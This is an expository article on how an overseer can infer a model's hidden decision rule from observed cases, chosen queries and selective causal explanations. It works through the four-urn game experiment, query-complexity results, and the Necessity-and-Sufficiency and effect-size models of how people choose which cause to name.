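# Causal explanations for inferring a model's hidden decision rule

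## What a hidden decision rule is and how an explanation can point to it

A decision rule is the function that maps the features of a case to a model's output. A feature is a property of a case that the rule may or may not use. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The number of legs, the number of wings and the presence of a stinger are features, and "Label it a bee if it has a stinger" could be part of the system's decision rule.

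In Miller's table of the four kinds, though, the bee is the only animal with a stinger and also the only one with four wings. A system that uses the stinger and one that uses the wings will therefore give the same label to every intact specimen. They can differ only on an unusual one, such as a bee that has lost its stinger. Someone who sees only the labels cannot tell which system they have, and in this sense the decision rule is hidden. This is the usual situation in machine learning, because training produces the function and no programmer writes it out. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes such functions as holding millions of interdependent values, possibly too many for anyone to comprehend the full criteria behind a decision.

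An overseer is the person, or the AI system acting for a person, who tries to find the rule. The overseer can collect cases with their outcomes and reason from those (observation alone), or can also receive a short causal explanation with each case, such as "a bee, because it has a stinger". Each explanation covers one decision and mentions one or two features. The most direct experiment on whether such short explanations can reveal a whole rule used people and a game of chance, and involved no AI system.

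### Why outcomes leave the rule open

Suppose a rule uses at most two features, A and B, and in one case both are present and the outcome occurs. This case fits the rule "A and B", where the outcome needs both features, but it also fits "A or B", where either is enough, and "A", where B has no effect.

| Case | "A and B" | "A or B" | "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present, B present | occurs | occurs | occurs |
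| A present, B absent | does not occur | occurs | occurs |
| A absent, B present | does not occur | occurs | does not occur |
| A absent, B absent | does not occur | does not occur | does not occur |

Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, set out the problem this way and then add a second case in which A is present, B is absent, and the outcome still occurs. This rules out "A and B". The other two rules remain possible, and only a case with B and without A can distinguish them. If such cases are rare, the overseer may wait a long time for one.

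### What it means to cause one decision

An explanation addresses a single case and usually starts from a counterfactual, a supposition about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, would the label still have been "bee" if this animal had had no stinger? On the account that Miller traces to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. People seem to imagine such alternatives. In one experiment that Miller describes, researchers tracked the eyes of people watching two balls collide near a gate, and the viewers' gaze followed the path one ball would have taken without the collision.

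The simple test fails when either of two features would be enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the rule is "A or B" and both are present. Removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome, so by the simple test neither caused it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of an actual cause, which Miller recommends to AI researchers, fixes this by letting the tester change other features first. If B is set to absent, the outcome depends on A, so A is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is B. The definition also requires that a cause contain nothing irrelevant. Loosely, an actual cause is a feature, or a set of features, that played a part in producing the outcome of a given case.

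### The cause people name

Most outcomes have many actual causes, and people mention few of them. When lightning starts a forest fire, people name the lightning as the cause and leave out the oxygen, although Konuk (2025) points out in *Causal explanations and continuous computation* that both are objectively necessary.

Philosophers and psychologists call this causal selection, which is a different task from working out what the causes were. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) distinguishes inferring what actually happened from highlighting which causes contributed most, and notes that few researchers have studied the two together. An example from Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2026) shows the difference. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock gets there first, and the bottle shatters. Only Suzy's throw is a cause, however often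 either of them throws rocks. In the fire, both conditions are causes, but people still rank them.

Much of that ranking depends on normality, which is how usual or expected a feature's value is. Lightning is rare, so it is less normal than oxygen, which is always present. Psychologists also apply the word to norms of conduct. In a standard story that Woodward retells, staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but professors may not, so a professor who takes one does something abnormal. For balls in urns, normality is simply probability. Oxygen is an imperfect example because Cheng and Novick found in experiments that people do not count an ever-present factor as a cause at all. Woodward therefore prefers dry leaves, which are common but not always present.

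A selective explanation is true and names only the cause or causes people would judge most important. For a fire, it might be "because of the lightning". An unselective explanation is also true, but it names actual causes without choosing them by importance. An example is "because of the dry leaves", which many listeners would find odd.

### How one named cause could reveal a rule

Selective explanations seem like a bad way to teach a rule. Konuk compares two remarks about a car. "It started because the driver turned the key, and turning the key turns on the engine" describes part of the mechanism, which the listener can add to what they already know. "It started because the driver turned the key" only emphasizes the key, without mentioning fuel, the battery, or how any of these combine. Navarre and colleagues also raise the worry that the choice of cause may reflect only the explainer's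 taste.

Explainers may be regular in which feature they choose to name, and this can reveal the rule. Suppose an explainer who knows the rule always names A when the rule is "A and B" and always names B when it is "A or B". A listener who knows this habit and hears "because of A" can infer that the outcome needed both features, even though the explainer never mentioned B. If the explainer had picked a feature arbitrarily, the same explanation would not have distinguished the two rules. Real preferences are less regular and vary with normality, so the listener also needs some idea of how usual each feature is.

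### From philosophy to explainable AI

Philosophers long doubted that people follow any regular pattern in choosing which of an event's conditions to call its cause. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) traces this doubt to John Stuart Mill, who called all the conditions an event needs its "total cause" and thought it "capricious" to pick one of them. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a famous example in 1959, in which people blame a fire on the dropped cigarette and leave out the oxygen. Lewis called this kind of selection "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaffer reported that philosophers generally dismissed it as groundless.

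Franklin-Hall disagrees, arguing that the few factors that get into an explanation follow a pattern, in science as much as in daily life. The proposal is that a good explanation strikes the best balance between making the outcome stable and leaving open other ways the world might be. Franklin-Hall also discusses a rival account by the philosopher Kenneth Waters, using the example of a red-eyed fruit fly. On Waters's account, the cause of the red eyes is a gene when the fly is compared with flies that differ from it only in that gene, but it is the temperature when the same fly is compared with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures. If Waters is right, a listener who does not know which comparison the speaker has in mind can draw the wrong lesson from a true statement.

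Psychologists meanwhile found evidence that people select causes in regular ways. In the 1980s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". When Jones had taken an unusual route home, people tended to change the route. When he had taken his normal route but left early, they more often changed the departure time. Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski then proposed that people explain an event by whatever was abnormal about it. On this account, people say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention oxygen, because every launch has oxygen and few have faulty seals. Woodward reviews the later experiments and concludes that selection has regular patterns and often serves a purpose, such as identifying the best factor to intervene on, though people sometimes choose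 a cause that doesn't serve the purpose well.

Miller's survey, first published in 2017, applied this work to explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It covered more than 250 social science publications on explanation. One of its four main findings was that explanations are selective, since people rarely expect to hear an event's complete cause. AI researchers already had methods for selecting the features that mattered to a decision, but Miller knew of no study that based the selection on how people select causes. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues built on this argument and called for explanations that are selective, interactive and contrastive (a contrastive explanation says why one thing happened rather than another).

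They also warned that much of explainable AI consisted of simplified models fitted around a single decision, which can be reliable near that decision but misleading about the rest of the function. Miller had deliberately focused on why particular decisions occur, not on general theories of a system. It was therefore still an open question whether an overseer can use explanations of single decisions to infer the rule behind all of them.

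### The four-urn game

Navarre and colleagues built a game in which that question has a checkable answer. The game has four urns, A, B, C and D, each with its own mixture of coloured and white balls. In every round the player draws one ball from each urn and wins or loses. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for D. These chances stand in for normality, so a coloured ball is expected from A and surprising from D.

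A fixed rule settles the outcome, and nobody tells the player what it is. The player wins if the balls from A and D are both coloured, or if the ball from C is coloured. In logical notation this is

WIN ← (A ∧ D) ∨ C,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Urn B makes no difference. The parallel with a model is direct: each urn is a feature, winning or losing is the output, and the player sits in the overseer's chair. The researchers wanted a rule that mixes "and" with "or" because people's preferences among causes differ between the two.

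Players press a button ten times, each time seeing a draw and its outcome. The draws look random, but the researchers controlled them so that everyone saw the same ten in varying order, as explained in *Explanations in the Form of Causal Selection Judgements Assist with Abduction*, a poster on the same game (Navarre, Konuk and Mascarenhas, 2023). *Inferences from Causal Selection Explanation*, a set of slides (Navarre, Konuk and colleagues, 2024), gives the counts and odds of each combination. The ten draws include four distinct cases.

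| Coloured balls | White balls | Times seen | Chance of this draw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 4 | 29.16% | loss |
| A, C | B, D | 4 | 12.96% | win |
| B | A, C, D | 1 | 3.24% | loss |
| A, B, C, D | none | 1 | 2.16% | win |

Over the repeated draws, the colours come up at close to their odds. A's ball is coloured in nine draws out of ten, B's in six, C's in five (one more than its odds predict) and D's in one. Each urn yields both colours at least once, so players can see that either could have come up. The researchers also kept only cases in which two psychological models of causal selection agreed on the main cause, which excludes cases where it is unclear which cause a selective explanation should cite.

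Even in these few cases, an explainer has a lot of choice. In the loss with A and B coloured, a coloured ball from C would have turned the round into a win, and so would one from D, since A was already coloured. An explainer could blame C, blame D, or give a plural cause, which names both together as one cause ("because of C and D"). In the win with all four balls coloured, no single change would have undone the result, because the player would still have won through A and D without C, and through C without A or D.

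A player who sees only the outcomes could easily infer the wrong rule, that you win when the ball from C is coloured. In the ten draws, C's ball is coloured in every win and white in every loss. But coloured balls from A and D win even when C's ball is white, and none of the ten draws has that combination.

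## What observation alone can settle, and what full observation costs

The ten draws of the four-urn game fit the true rule ("A and D, or C"), the simpler rule "C", and thousands of others.

### Counting the rules that fit

Each of the four urns gives a coloured or a white ball, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A rule assigns a win or a loss to each combination, which makes 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules, the figure Navarre and colleagues give in their slides. Seeing the outcome of one combination halves the number of rules still possible, and seeing the same combination again changes nothing. The four distinct cases therefore leave 2^12 = 4,096 rules.

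Most of these rules are odd. Under one of them, for example, the player wins whenever the balls from B and D are both coloured or both white. An overseer who can assume something about the kind of rule to expect has far fewer to consider.

| Assumption about the rule | Rules before any draw | Rules that fit the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| It uses at most three urns | 942 | 73 |
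| A coloured ball never turns a win into a loss | 168 | 31 |
| It uses at most two urns | 70 | 6 |
| It uses at most one urn | 10 | 1 |

The single rule in the bottom row is "C". The true rule uses three urns, so an overseer who assumes that only one matters becomes certain of the wrong rule. A milder preference for simplicity also favours "C". Navarre and colleagues simulated a guesser that initially gives more probability to rules with fewer urns. After the four cases, without explanations, the simulated guesser ranks "C" first and the true rule 67th.

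### Waiting for the case that decides

Only a draw with A and D coloured and C white can distinguish the rule "C" from the true rule. Such a draw has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054, so the chance of not seeing one in ten random draws is 0.946^10, or about 57%. A player needs 54 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Seeing all 16 combinations takes much longer. The rarest one has white balls from A and B and coloured balls from C and D. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0016, or about once in 625 draws. A player would need roughly 2,100 draws for a 95% chance of seeing every combination.

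Whether the overseer needs the rare cases depends on the purpose. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Learning a rule exactly may require seeing every rare case, but a learner succeeds in this framework if, with high probability, its guess is wrong on only a small share of new cases from the same source. By this standard, "C" is a decent answer, since it is wrong on 5.4% of draws.

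The guarantee holds only while the source stays the same. If someone refilled urn D so that 90% of its balls were coloured, the deciding combination would occur with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, and "C" would be wrong almost half the time. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. An overseer who has only watched a model on ordinary cases has the same problem when conditions change.

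### Choosing the cases instead

An overseer who can set the inputs doesn't have to wait. They can query the model by sending it a chosen case and reading the output, and 16 queries give full observation of the urn game. No method can guarantee finding an arbitrary rule with fewer, because a yes-or-no answer can't be sure to remove more than half of the remaining rules, and getting from 65,536 rules to one takes 16 halvings. If the overseer has already narrowed the choice to "C" and the true rule, a single query with A and D coloured and C white decides between them.

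Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations to query, so ten features need 1,024 queries, twenty need over a million and thirty need over a billion.

The overseer needs far fewer observations if the rule uses only a few of the features. Computer scientists call a rule that depends on at most k of its n features a k-junta. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, study how many queries it takes to identify one exactly. For every group of k features, the queries have to include all 2^k combinations of their values. To see why, suppose the overseer never tries A and D coloured with C white, and the model answers "no" to everything else. The overseer then cannot tell a rule that never gives "yes" from a rule that gives "yes" only on that combination.

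Covering every group of k features takes a number of queries on the order of 2^k log n at the least. Bshouty and Costa prove that 2k × 2^(k+1) × ln(2n) queries are enough to identify the rule, even if the overseer chooses them all in advance. For rules that use at most three features, their formula gives these figures:

| Features | All combinations | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 288 |
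| 20 | 1,048,576 | 355 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 730 |

An overseer who picks each query after seeing the previous answers often needs fewer queries. Servedio describes a binary search for the features that matter. The search starts with two cases that have different outcomes, such as the loss with A and B coloured and the win with all four coloured, which differ in C and D. The overseer then queries a case halfway between them, with A, B and C coloured. It wins, so changing C alone changed the outcome, and the rule must use C. With 1,000 features, about ten steps are enough to find one that matters.

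D is harder to find because it makes a difference only when A is coloured and C is white. Features like D limit how far the number of queries can fall. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) contains a proof that any non-quantum query method needs on the order of 2^k + log n queries, even to get four-fifths of the cases right.

Without queries, computing time also becomes a problem. Servedio reports that, for random cases from an arbitrary source, no known method is faster than brute force, which takes on the order of n^k steps to find k relevant features among n. For three features out of 1,000, that is about a billion steps. With queries, the time grows only as a polynomial in n and 2^k.

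All these savings depend on the assumption that the rule uses few features. If it uses a fourth feature in rare cases, an overseer who planned for three may never notice.

### The cases a good teacher would pick

A teacher who already knows the rule could choose the most useful cases to show. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the number of cases such a teacher must show to rule out every other rule in the class, when teaching the hardest rule. They also prove that identifying a rule by queries takes at least this many, because any queries that single out the rule would also teach it. For the class of all 65,536 rules, the teaching dimension is 16, since each combination the teacher leaves out doubles the number of rules that fit.

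Narrower classes are easier to teach. Goldman and Kearns consider rules that join a known number of alternatives with "or". Each alternative is one feature or several joined by "and", and the rules never use "not". The teacher needs at most as many cases as the number of features mentioned plus the number of alternatives. "A and D, or C" mentions three features and has two alternatives, so their method needs five cases.

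| Coloured balls | Outcome | What the learner can conclude | Chance of this draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | win | A and D are enough | 2.16% |
| A | loss | A alone is not enough | 19.44% |
| D | loss | D alone is not enough | 0.24% |
| C | win | C alone is enough | 1.44% |
| none | loss | a win needs at least one coloured ball | 2.16% |

The learner must know that there are only two alternatives, because these cases would not rule out a third such as "B and D". None of the five is among the ten draws that players saw, and D alone comes up about once in 417 draws. So even a very short lesson can depend on cases that an observer would rarely see.

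Goldman and Kearns also describe a class that is as hard to teach as any class can be. It contains the rule that always answers "yes" and, for each combination, a rule that answers "yes" to everything except that one. A teacher can reveal an exception with a single case, but has to go through every combination to show that there is none, which with twenty features means 1,048,576 cases. An overseer who wants to confirm that a model never departs from its usual behaviour also has to check every combination, unless something else limits the possible rules.

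Teaching dimension counts only cases and their outcomes, and its definition rules out any private code between teacher and learner. A selective explanation also names a cause, so the lower limits above don't apply to explained cases.

### Choosing cases and watching them

These results describe ideal learners. People and language models learn less from the cases they see, and how much they learn seems to depend on whether they chose the cases themselves.

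In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine and four objects. They had to work out which objects could switch the machine on, and whether it needed all of those objects or any one of them. A third chose their own tests, and another third each watched one chooser's tests. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69% of the choosers identified them, against 45% of the watchers. Both groups had the same evidence, so the gap can't be due to more informative tests. The remaining third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded.

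The choosers also needed more tests to find rules with "and", averaging 9.6 compared with 6.4 for rules with "or". The researchers also let six language models choose tests. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials with "and", while the weakest model, deepseek-chat, did so in one.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o, a much older model, tried to work out hidden list-processing programs, formal languages and equations. Given random cases, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method continued to improve up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further cases itself. When the researchers gave it those same cases as plain observations, it did worse than when it had chosen them. The chosen cases weren't reliably better for the statistical method either.

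Queries can help a learner by covering combinations that rarely come up and by letting it test its current guess. An overseer who only reads someone else's test log still sees the rare combinations but may lose much of the benefit of testing guesses. Newer models may make better use of such a log than GPT-4o did.

### What the 2024 experiment compared

In the urn experiment, Navarre and colleagues compared people who saw explained cases with people who saw the same cases unexplained. No participant saw all 16 outcomes or could choose a draw. The experiment can therefore test whether explanations add something to four distinct cases, which selective ones did, but it can't show whether four explained cases are as good as 16 queries. Konuk's 2025 report of the experiment describes the same three groups, none of which had full observation.

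No published study seems to have made that comparison with people. The closest is *Show and tell*, by Nam, Hughes and colleagues, which asked 156 people to work out which parts of a three-part device activated which others. Some saw only the device's activity, some received only true explanations, and some received both. After ten trials, people who had only watched got about 44% of the connections right, no better than at the start. Those with only explanations got about 71% right, and those with both got about 67%. The researchers also calculated the best accuracy possible with unlimited trials, but no participant had that much evidence. The device also worked partly at random, so even unlimited observation would have differed from seeing the 16 fixed outcomes of the urn game.

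In the urn game, the 16 outcomes together are the rule, so an explanation can't give any more information about it to someone who has seen them all. It might still help that person put the rule into words.

### When to query, when to wait and when to ask for an explanation

If the overseer can set the inputs and there are up to about ten features, running every combination is usually best. A thousand automated queries are often feasible, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. With more features, if there is some reason to think only a few matter, the overseer can search for those and then try all their combinations. Whenever two candidate rules remain, the most useful query is a case on which they disagree. All the counts above assume that the listed features determine the output. If a model's answers vary from run to run, each case needs several queries.

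Observation alone makes sense when the overseer has only records of past decisions, or wants to know how often a guess about the model's rule will fail in ordinary use. If the guess correctly predicts n fresh random cases in a row, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of all such cases. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 correct predictions in a row. This gives no assurance about rare combinations or changed conditions.

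An explanation adds most when the deciding cases are rare, the overseer can't produce them, and a simple wrong rule fits everything so far. Suppose the player loses with A and B coloured, and someone truthfully explains that this was "because of C and D". The rule must then use D. This removes only 16 of the 4,096 remaining rules, but the rule "C" is one of them. If a query later becomes possible, the explanation also gives the overseer a reason to colour A and D, leave C white, and see whether the player wins.

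## Choosing which cause an explanation should name

An explainer who knows the rule of the four-urn game can choose an explanation for any draw in four steps:

1. List the actual causes of the outcome.
2. Imagine alternatives to the draw, in which some balls come out in the other colour.
3. Give each candidate cause a causal strength score, a number for how closely the cause and the outcome vary together across the imagined alternatives.
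4. Name the candidate with the highest score.

Navarre and colleagues used scores from two published models of how people judge causes to choose the selective explanations for their experiment, so no person had to explain a draw. Because the procedure needs the rule as an input, scoring causes is much harder in a large deployed model, whose rule nobody can write down.

### Listing the actual causes

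For the first step, Navarre and colleagues give a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition in which the tester may hold other features at their actual values but may not change them. A set of features is an actual cause if changing all of them would have changed the outcome but changing only some of them would not have. Each part of an actual cause also counts as an actual cause.

When all four balls are coloured, undoing the win takes two white balls, either from A and C or from C and D. A, C and D are therefore actual causes of this win, and B is not.

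The researchers' lists of causes are looser than their definition. In the loss with A and B coloured, C and D are each a cause alone, so the pair "C and D" contains more than it needs. It still counted as a candidate and became the selective explanation for that draw. Including that pair seems harmless, but "A and C", which the researchers list as a cause of the win with A and C coloured, is harder to defend. D's ball was white in that draw, so A's ball made no difference.

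### The two patterns a score must reproduce

Suppose flowers need both water and fertilizer to grow well, and they usually get water but rarely fertilizer. When the flowers grow well, people tend to name the fertilizer as the cause. When an outcome needs all of its causes, people name the abnormal one, a pattern psychologists call abnormal inflation.

The preference reverses when any one cause is enough to produce the effect, a pattern called abnormal deflation. Konuk gives the example of a garden in a dry region where sprinklers run every day. One day it also rains. Either the sprinklers or the rain alone would have watered the plants, and people tend to credit the sprinklers, which are the normal cause. Researchers have found both patterns in several domains, from moral judgement to scientific explanation.

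Both patterns make sense if people favour the cause that tends to vary with the outcome. Water is nearly always present, so good growth depends mostly on whether there is fertilizer. In the garden, the plants are wet whenever the sprinklers run, and rain seldom wets them on a day when the sprinklers are off.

Konuk points out that people show the same preferences after someone tells them a rule once, with no repeated cases to learn from. The scoring models therefore measure how cause and outcome vary together across cases that a person imagines.

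### Imagining alternatives to a case

Konuk compares explaining an event to finding out why a computer is slow. You close some tabs, let the machine cool or pause a download, and check after each change whether the computer speeds up. You try the changes that come to mind first, and you leave most things as they are. People seem to do something similar in their heads. They imagine likely alternatives more often than unlikely ones, and they stay fairly close to what happened.

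A parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how close they stay. For each urn, the ball keeps its actual colour with probability s. Otherwise the explainer imagines a fresh draw from that urn. The chance that an imagined alternative has a coloured ball from urn V is therefore

q(V) = s × v + (1 − s) × P(V),

where v is 1 if the actual ball was coloured and 0 if it was white, and P(V) is the share of coloured balls in the urn. At s = 0 the actual draw has no influence, and at s = 1 nothing ever changes.

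### The Necessity and Sufficiency Model

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed this model in 2017. Its score combines two questions about a cause. Would the outcome have failed without it? And would adding the cause bring the outcome about in other circumstances? In the notation of Navarre and colleagues, slightly simplified, the score is

κ(X) = P(X = x′) × N + P(X = x\*) × S.

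- κ(X) is the causal strength score of the candidate cause X.
- x\* is the value X had in the actual case, and x′ is its other value.
- P is the probability across the imagined alternatives, so it comes from q above.
- N is necessity. It is 1 if changing X alone in the actual case would have changed the outcome, and 0 if not.
- S is sufficiency. Take the imagined alternatives in which X has its other value and the actual outcome does not occur. S is the share of them in which setting X to x\* would bring the outcome about.

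The 2017 version of the model had no parameter s. Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas added s to models of causal selection in 2023, and later researchers added it to this model. Navarre and colleagues set s to 0.15, a value fitted to people's judgements in earlier experiments.

In a simpler game, the player needs coloured balls from both A and D, and gets both. With s = 0.15, D's ball is coloured in 23.5% of the alternatives and A's in 91.5%. Both were necessary, so N is 1 for each. The rarer ball, D's, scores 0.765 × 1 + 0.235 × 0.915 = 0.98, while A's scores 0.085 × 1 + 0.915 × 0.235 = 0.30.

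If either coloured ball is enough, neither is necessary when both come up coloured, so N is 0. Each is always sufficient, so S is 1. The score then equals how often the ball is coloured, so the ball that is coloured more often scores higher.

### The Counterfactual Effect Size Model

Quillien and Lucas's own model asks how much the outcome changes, on average, when the cause changes. The score is

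κ(X) = E[ΔY / ΔX] × σ(X) / σ(Y).

- X is the candidate cause and Y is the outcome, each written as 1 or 0.
- ΔX is the change the explainer makes to X in an imagined alternative, and ΔY is the change in Y that follows.
- E is the average over all the imagined alternatives.
- σ(X) and σ(Y) are the standard deviations of X and Y across those alternatives, which measure how much each varies.

The ratio at the end gives more weight to causes that vary a lot. When the draws are independent, as in this game, the score equals the correlation between cause and outcome across the imagined alternatives. Navarre and colleagues set s to 0.73 for this model, again using earlier data.

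With these values of s, both models reproduce both patterns when A and D are coloured:

| Rule | Model | Score for A (common) | Score for D (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and D" | Necessity and Sufficiency | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| "A and D" | Counterfactual Effect Size | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| "A or D" | Necessity and Sufficiency | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| "A or D" | Counterfactual Effect Size | 0.49 | 0.14 |

### Scoring a win and a loss

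The next example uses the effect-size model to score a win with A and C coloured under the four-urn game's own rule, "A and D, or C". At s = 0.73, the ball from A is coloured in 97.3% of the imagined alternatives, the ball from C in 83.8% and the ball from D in 2.7%.

Changing C's ball changes the outcome unless A and D are both coloured, which is rare, so C's average effect is 0.974. The standard deviations of C and the outcome are almost equal (0.368 and 0.365), and C's score is 0.98. Changing A's ball changes the outcome only when D is coloured and C is white, which happens in 0.4% of the alternatives. A's score is 0.002, so the explanation is "because of C".

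In the loss where the balls from A and B are coloured, the candidate causes are the white balls from C and D. In the alternatives, the ball from A is now coloured 97.3% of the time, the ball from C 10.8% and the ball from D 2.7%. C's average effect is again 0.974, and its score after scaling is 0.89.

D's average effect is also large, at 0.868, because a coloured ball from D wins whenever A is coloured and C is white. But D's ball hardly ever changes in the alternatives, so it accounts for few of the imagined wins, and its score is only 0.42.

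The model scores "C and D" as one feature. Konuk defines a plural cause as the conjunction of its members, so the pair has the value 1 when both balls are white and 0 otherwise. The player loses in every alternative where both are white and in only 0.5% of the others. The score is 0.997, and the explanation is "because of C and D".

The Necessity and Sufficiency Model leads to the same choices. In the loss, it gives 0.95 to C, 0.67 to D and 1.00 to the pair. In the win, it gives 1.00 to C and 0.08 to A.

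The effect-size model gives these results for all four distinct draws:

| Coloured balls | Outcome | Cause to name | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | loss | C and D | 1.00 | C | 0.89 |
| A, C | win | C | 0.98 | A and C | 0.91 |
| B | loss | C | 0.97 | C and D | 0.92 |
| A, B, C, D | win | C | 0.48 | A and C | 0.44 |

Some of the margins are narrow, and they depend on s. In Konuk's two experiments, which used other urn games, the effect-size model fit best at s = 0.89 in one and s = 0.21 in the other. At s = 0.21, "C and D" would score 0.97 and C would score 0.92 in the loss with only B coloured, so the explanation would change. The choices for the other three draws would stay the same. An explainer who relies on these scores should therefore try several values of s and be wary of a choice that changes with them.

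### Do people judge a plural cause as a whole?

Psychologists had almost always asked people to rate one cause at a time. Konuk, working with Quillien and Salvador Mascarenhas, ran what they describe as the first systematic study of plural causes in causal selection. They first asked whether people judge "A and B" as a single cause or combine their separate opinions of A and B.

In the first experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three boxes, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of drawing a coloured ball, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. Participants saw a round in which all three balls were coloured, then rated statements such as "John won because he drew a colored ball from box A" from 1 to 9. The researchers analysed the answers of 356 people.

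People rated the 50% urn highest among the single causes, and they rated the 5% and 95% urns about equally. If they had rated pairs by averaging these single-cause ratings, they would have rated the 50% urn's pairs with the other two urns about equally. Instead they clearly preferred the pair with the 95% urn. This fits both scoring models, because most of the ways to win involve the 50% and 95% urns.

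People also rated pairs higher than single causes overall, which neither model predicted. Raters may have wanted a fuller account of what happened as well as its main cause. People who had already rated the pairs gave single causes lower ratings.

The second experiment used the rule "A and B, or C and D", which is closer to that of the four-urn game. The chances of a coloured ball were 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.9 for D, and the analysis included 311 people. When all four balls were coloured, people rated B and C highest as single causes but did not favour them as a pair. Pairs that form a complete route to winning, such as "A and B", had an average rating of 7.02, compared with 4.90 for pairs that mix the two routes, such as "A and C".

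The effect-size model wrongly rated "A and C" above "A and B". Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 in this round, compared with −0.18 for the Necessity and Sufficiency Model. Konuk attributes part of the effect-size model's error to features that are nearly always present. Adding such a feature to a cause barely changes the cause's correlation with the outcome, so the longer explanation scores almost as well as the shorter one.

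The same flaw appears in the four-urn game. In the win where the balls from A and C were coloured, "A and C" scores 0.91 although A contributed nothing. But in another of Konuk's rounds, where the balls from A, B and D were coloured and D played no part in the win, people marked down every combination that included D by more than the models predicted.

In the four-urn game, "A and D" is a complete route to the win when all four balls are coloured. The preference for complete routes also suggests that its score of 0.35 may be too low. Most people might still name C, because it is a complete route by itself.

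### Explaining a loss

The standard models did worst on losses. In one round of the second experiment, all four balls were white. The models predicted that people would blame B and C, the urns most likely to give a white ball, because a white ball on each side is enough to lose. People instead blamed A and D, where a white ball is more surprising. They also no longer took routes into account, rating mixed and unmixed pairs about the same (6.19 and 6.37). Both models' scores correlated negatively with people's ratings, at about −0.4.

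Konuk proposes that when people judge causes, they may picture a loss as a round with no coloured balls at all, which is a stronger condition than the rule sets for losing. Konuk thinks this picture guides their sense of what mattered, not that they misunderstand the rule. The idea comes from language, where "the boys didn't leave" usually means that none of them left, although logically "the boys left" is false if even one boy stayed.

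To test the idea, the researchers added a parameter w to both models. In each imagined alternative, with probability w, the model counts the round as a loss only if all four balls are white. Otherwise it uses the real losing condition. With w set to 0.77, the correlations for the all-white round rose to 0.82 for the effect-size model and 0.87 for the other. The researchers chose w to fit data that included this round, so the result shows that the idea can account for the ratings, but a new experiment is needed to show that it predicts them. Konuk's later neural-network model instead attributes the difference between wins and losses to the fact that a win needs only one complete route, while a loss requires every route to fail.

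This matters for the four-urn game because five of its ten draws are losses, and Navarre and colleagues used the standard models to explain them. Suppose people picture a loss there as white balls from A, C and D, the three urns in the rule. With w at 0.77 and s still at 0.73, the effect-size model keeps "C and D" for the loss with A and B coloured. For the loss with only B coloured, it switches from C to "A and C and D", which scores 0.89 against 0.54 for C. So at least one of the four selective explanations may not be the one people would naturally give.

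### Choosing what helps the listener

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts from the listener, whereas the scoring models start from the explainer's judgement. It discusses an old example in which a doctor attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a carriage-builder to a faulty brake. All three may be right about the causes. On this account, their explanations differ because their listeners have different decisions to make.

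Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as

goodness = reward after hearing the explanation − reward without it,

where the reward is what the listener can expect from the actions they will choose. A positive number means that the explanation helped. An explainer chooses the true statement that helps most, less a cost for statements that are long or hard to follow. The statement only has to name an actual cause, and everything else about a good explanation follows from its use.

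The main example is a house fire. Bob's neighbour's house, which had a thatched roof, burned down during a drought. Bob has a thatched roof too and wonders whether to replace it. He thinks four rules are equally likely: the fire needed only the thatch, only the drought, both, or either one. In fact it needed both, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four rules.

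Hearing about the thatch helps Bob more than hearing about the drought. Harding and colleagues assign a reward of 0 to replacing the roof. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. Before any explanation, Bob's expected reward for keeping the roof is −0.5. The thatch explanation lowers this to −1, which makes the right decision clearer, while the drought explanation raises it to about −0.33, which makes the decision less clear. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in every case, so the thatch explanation is more useful only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes, as the model allows.

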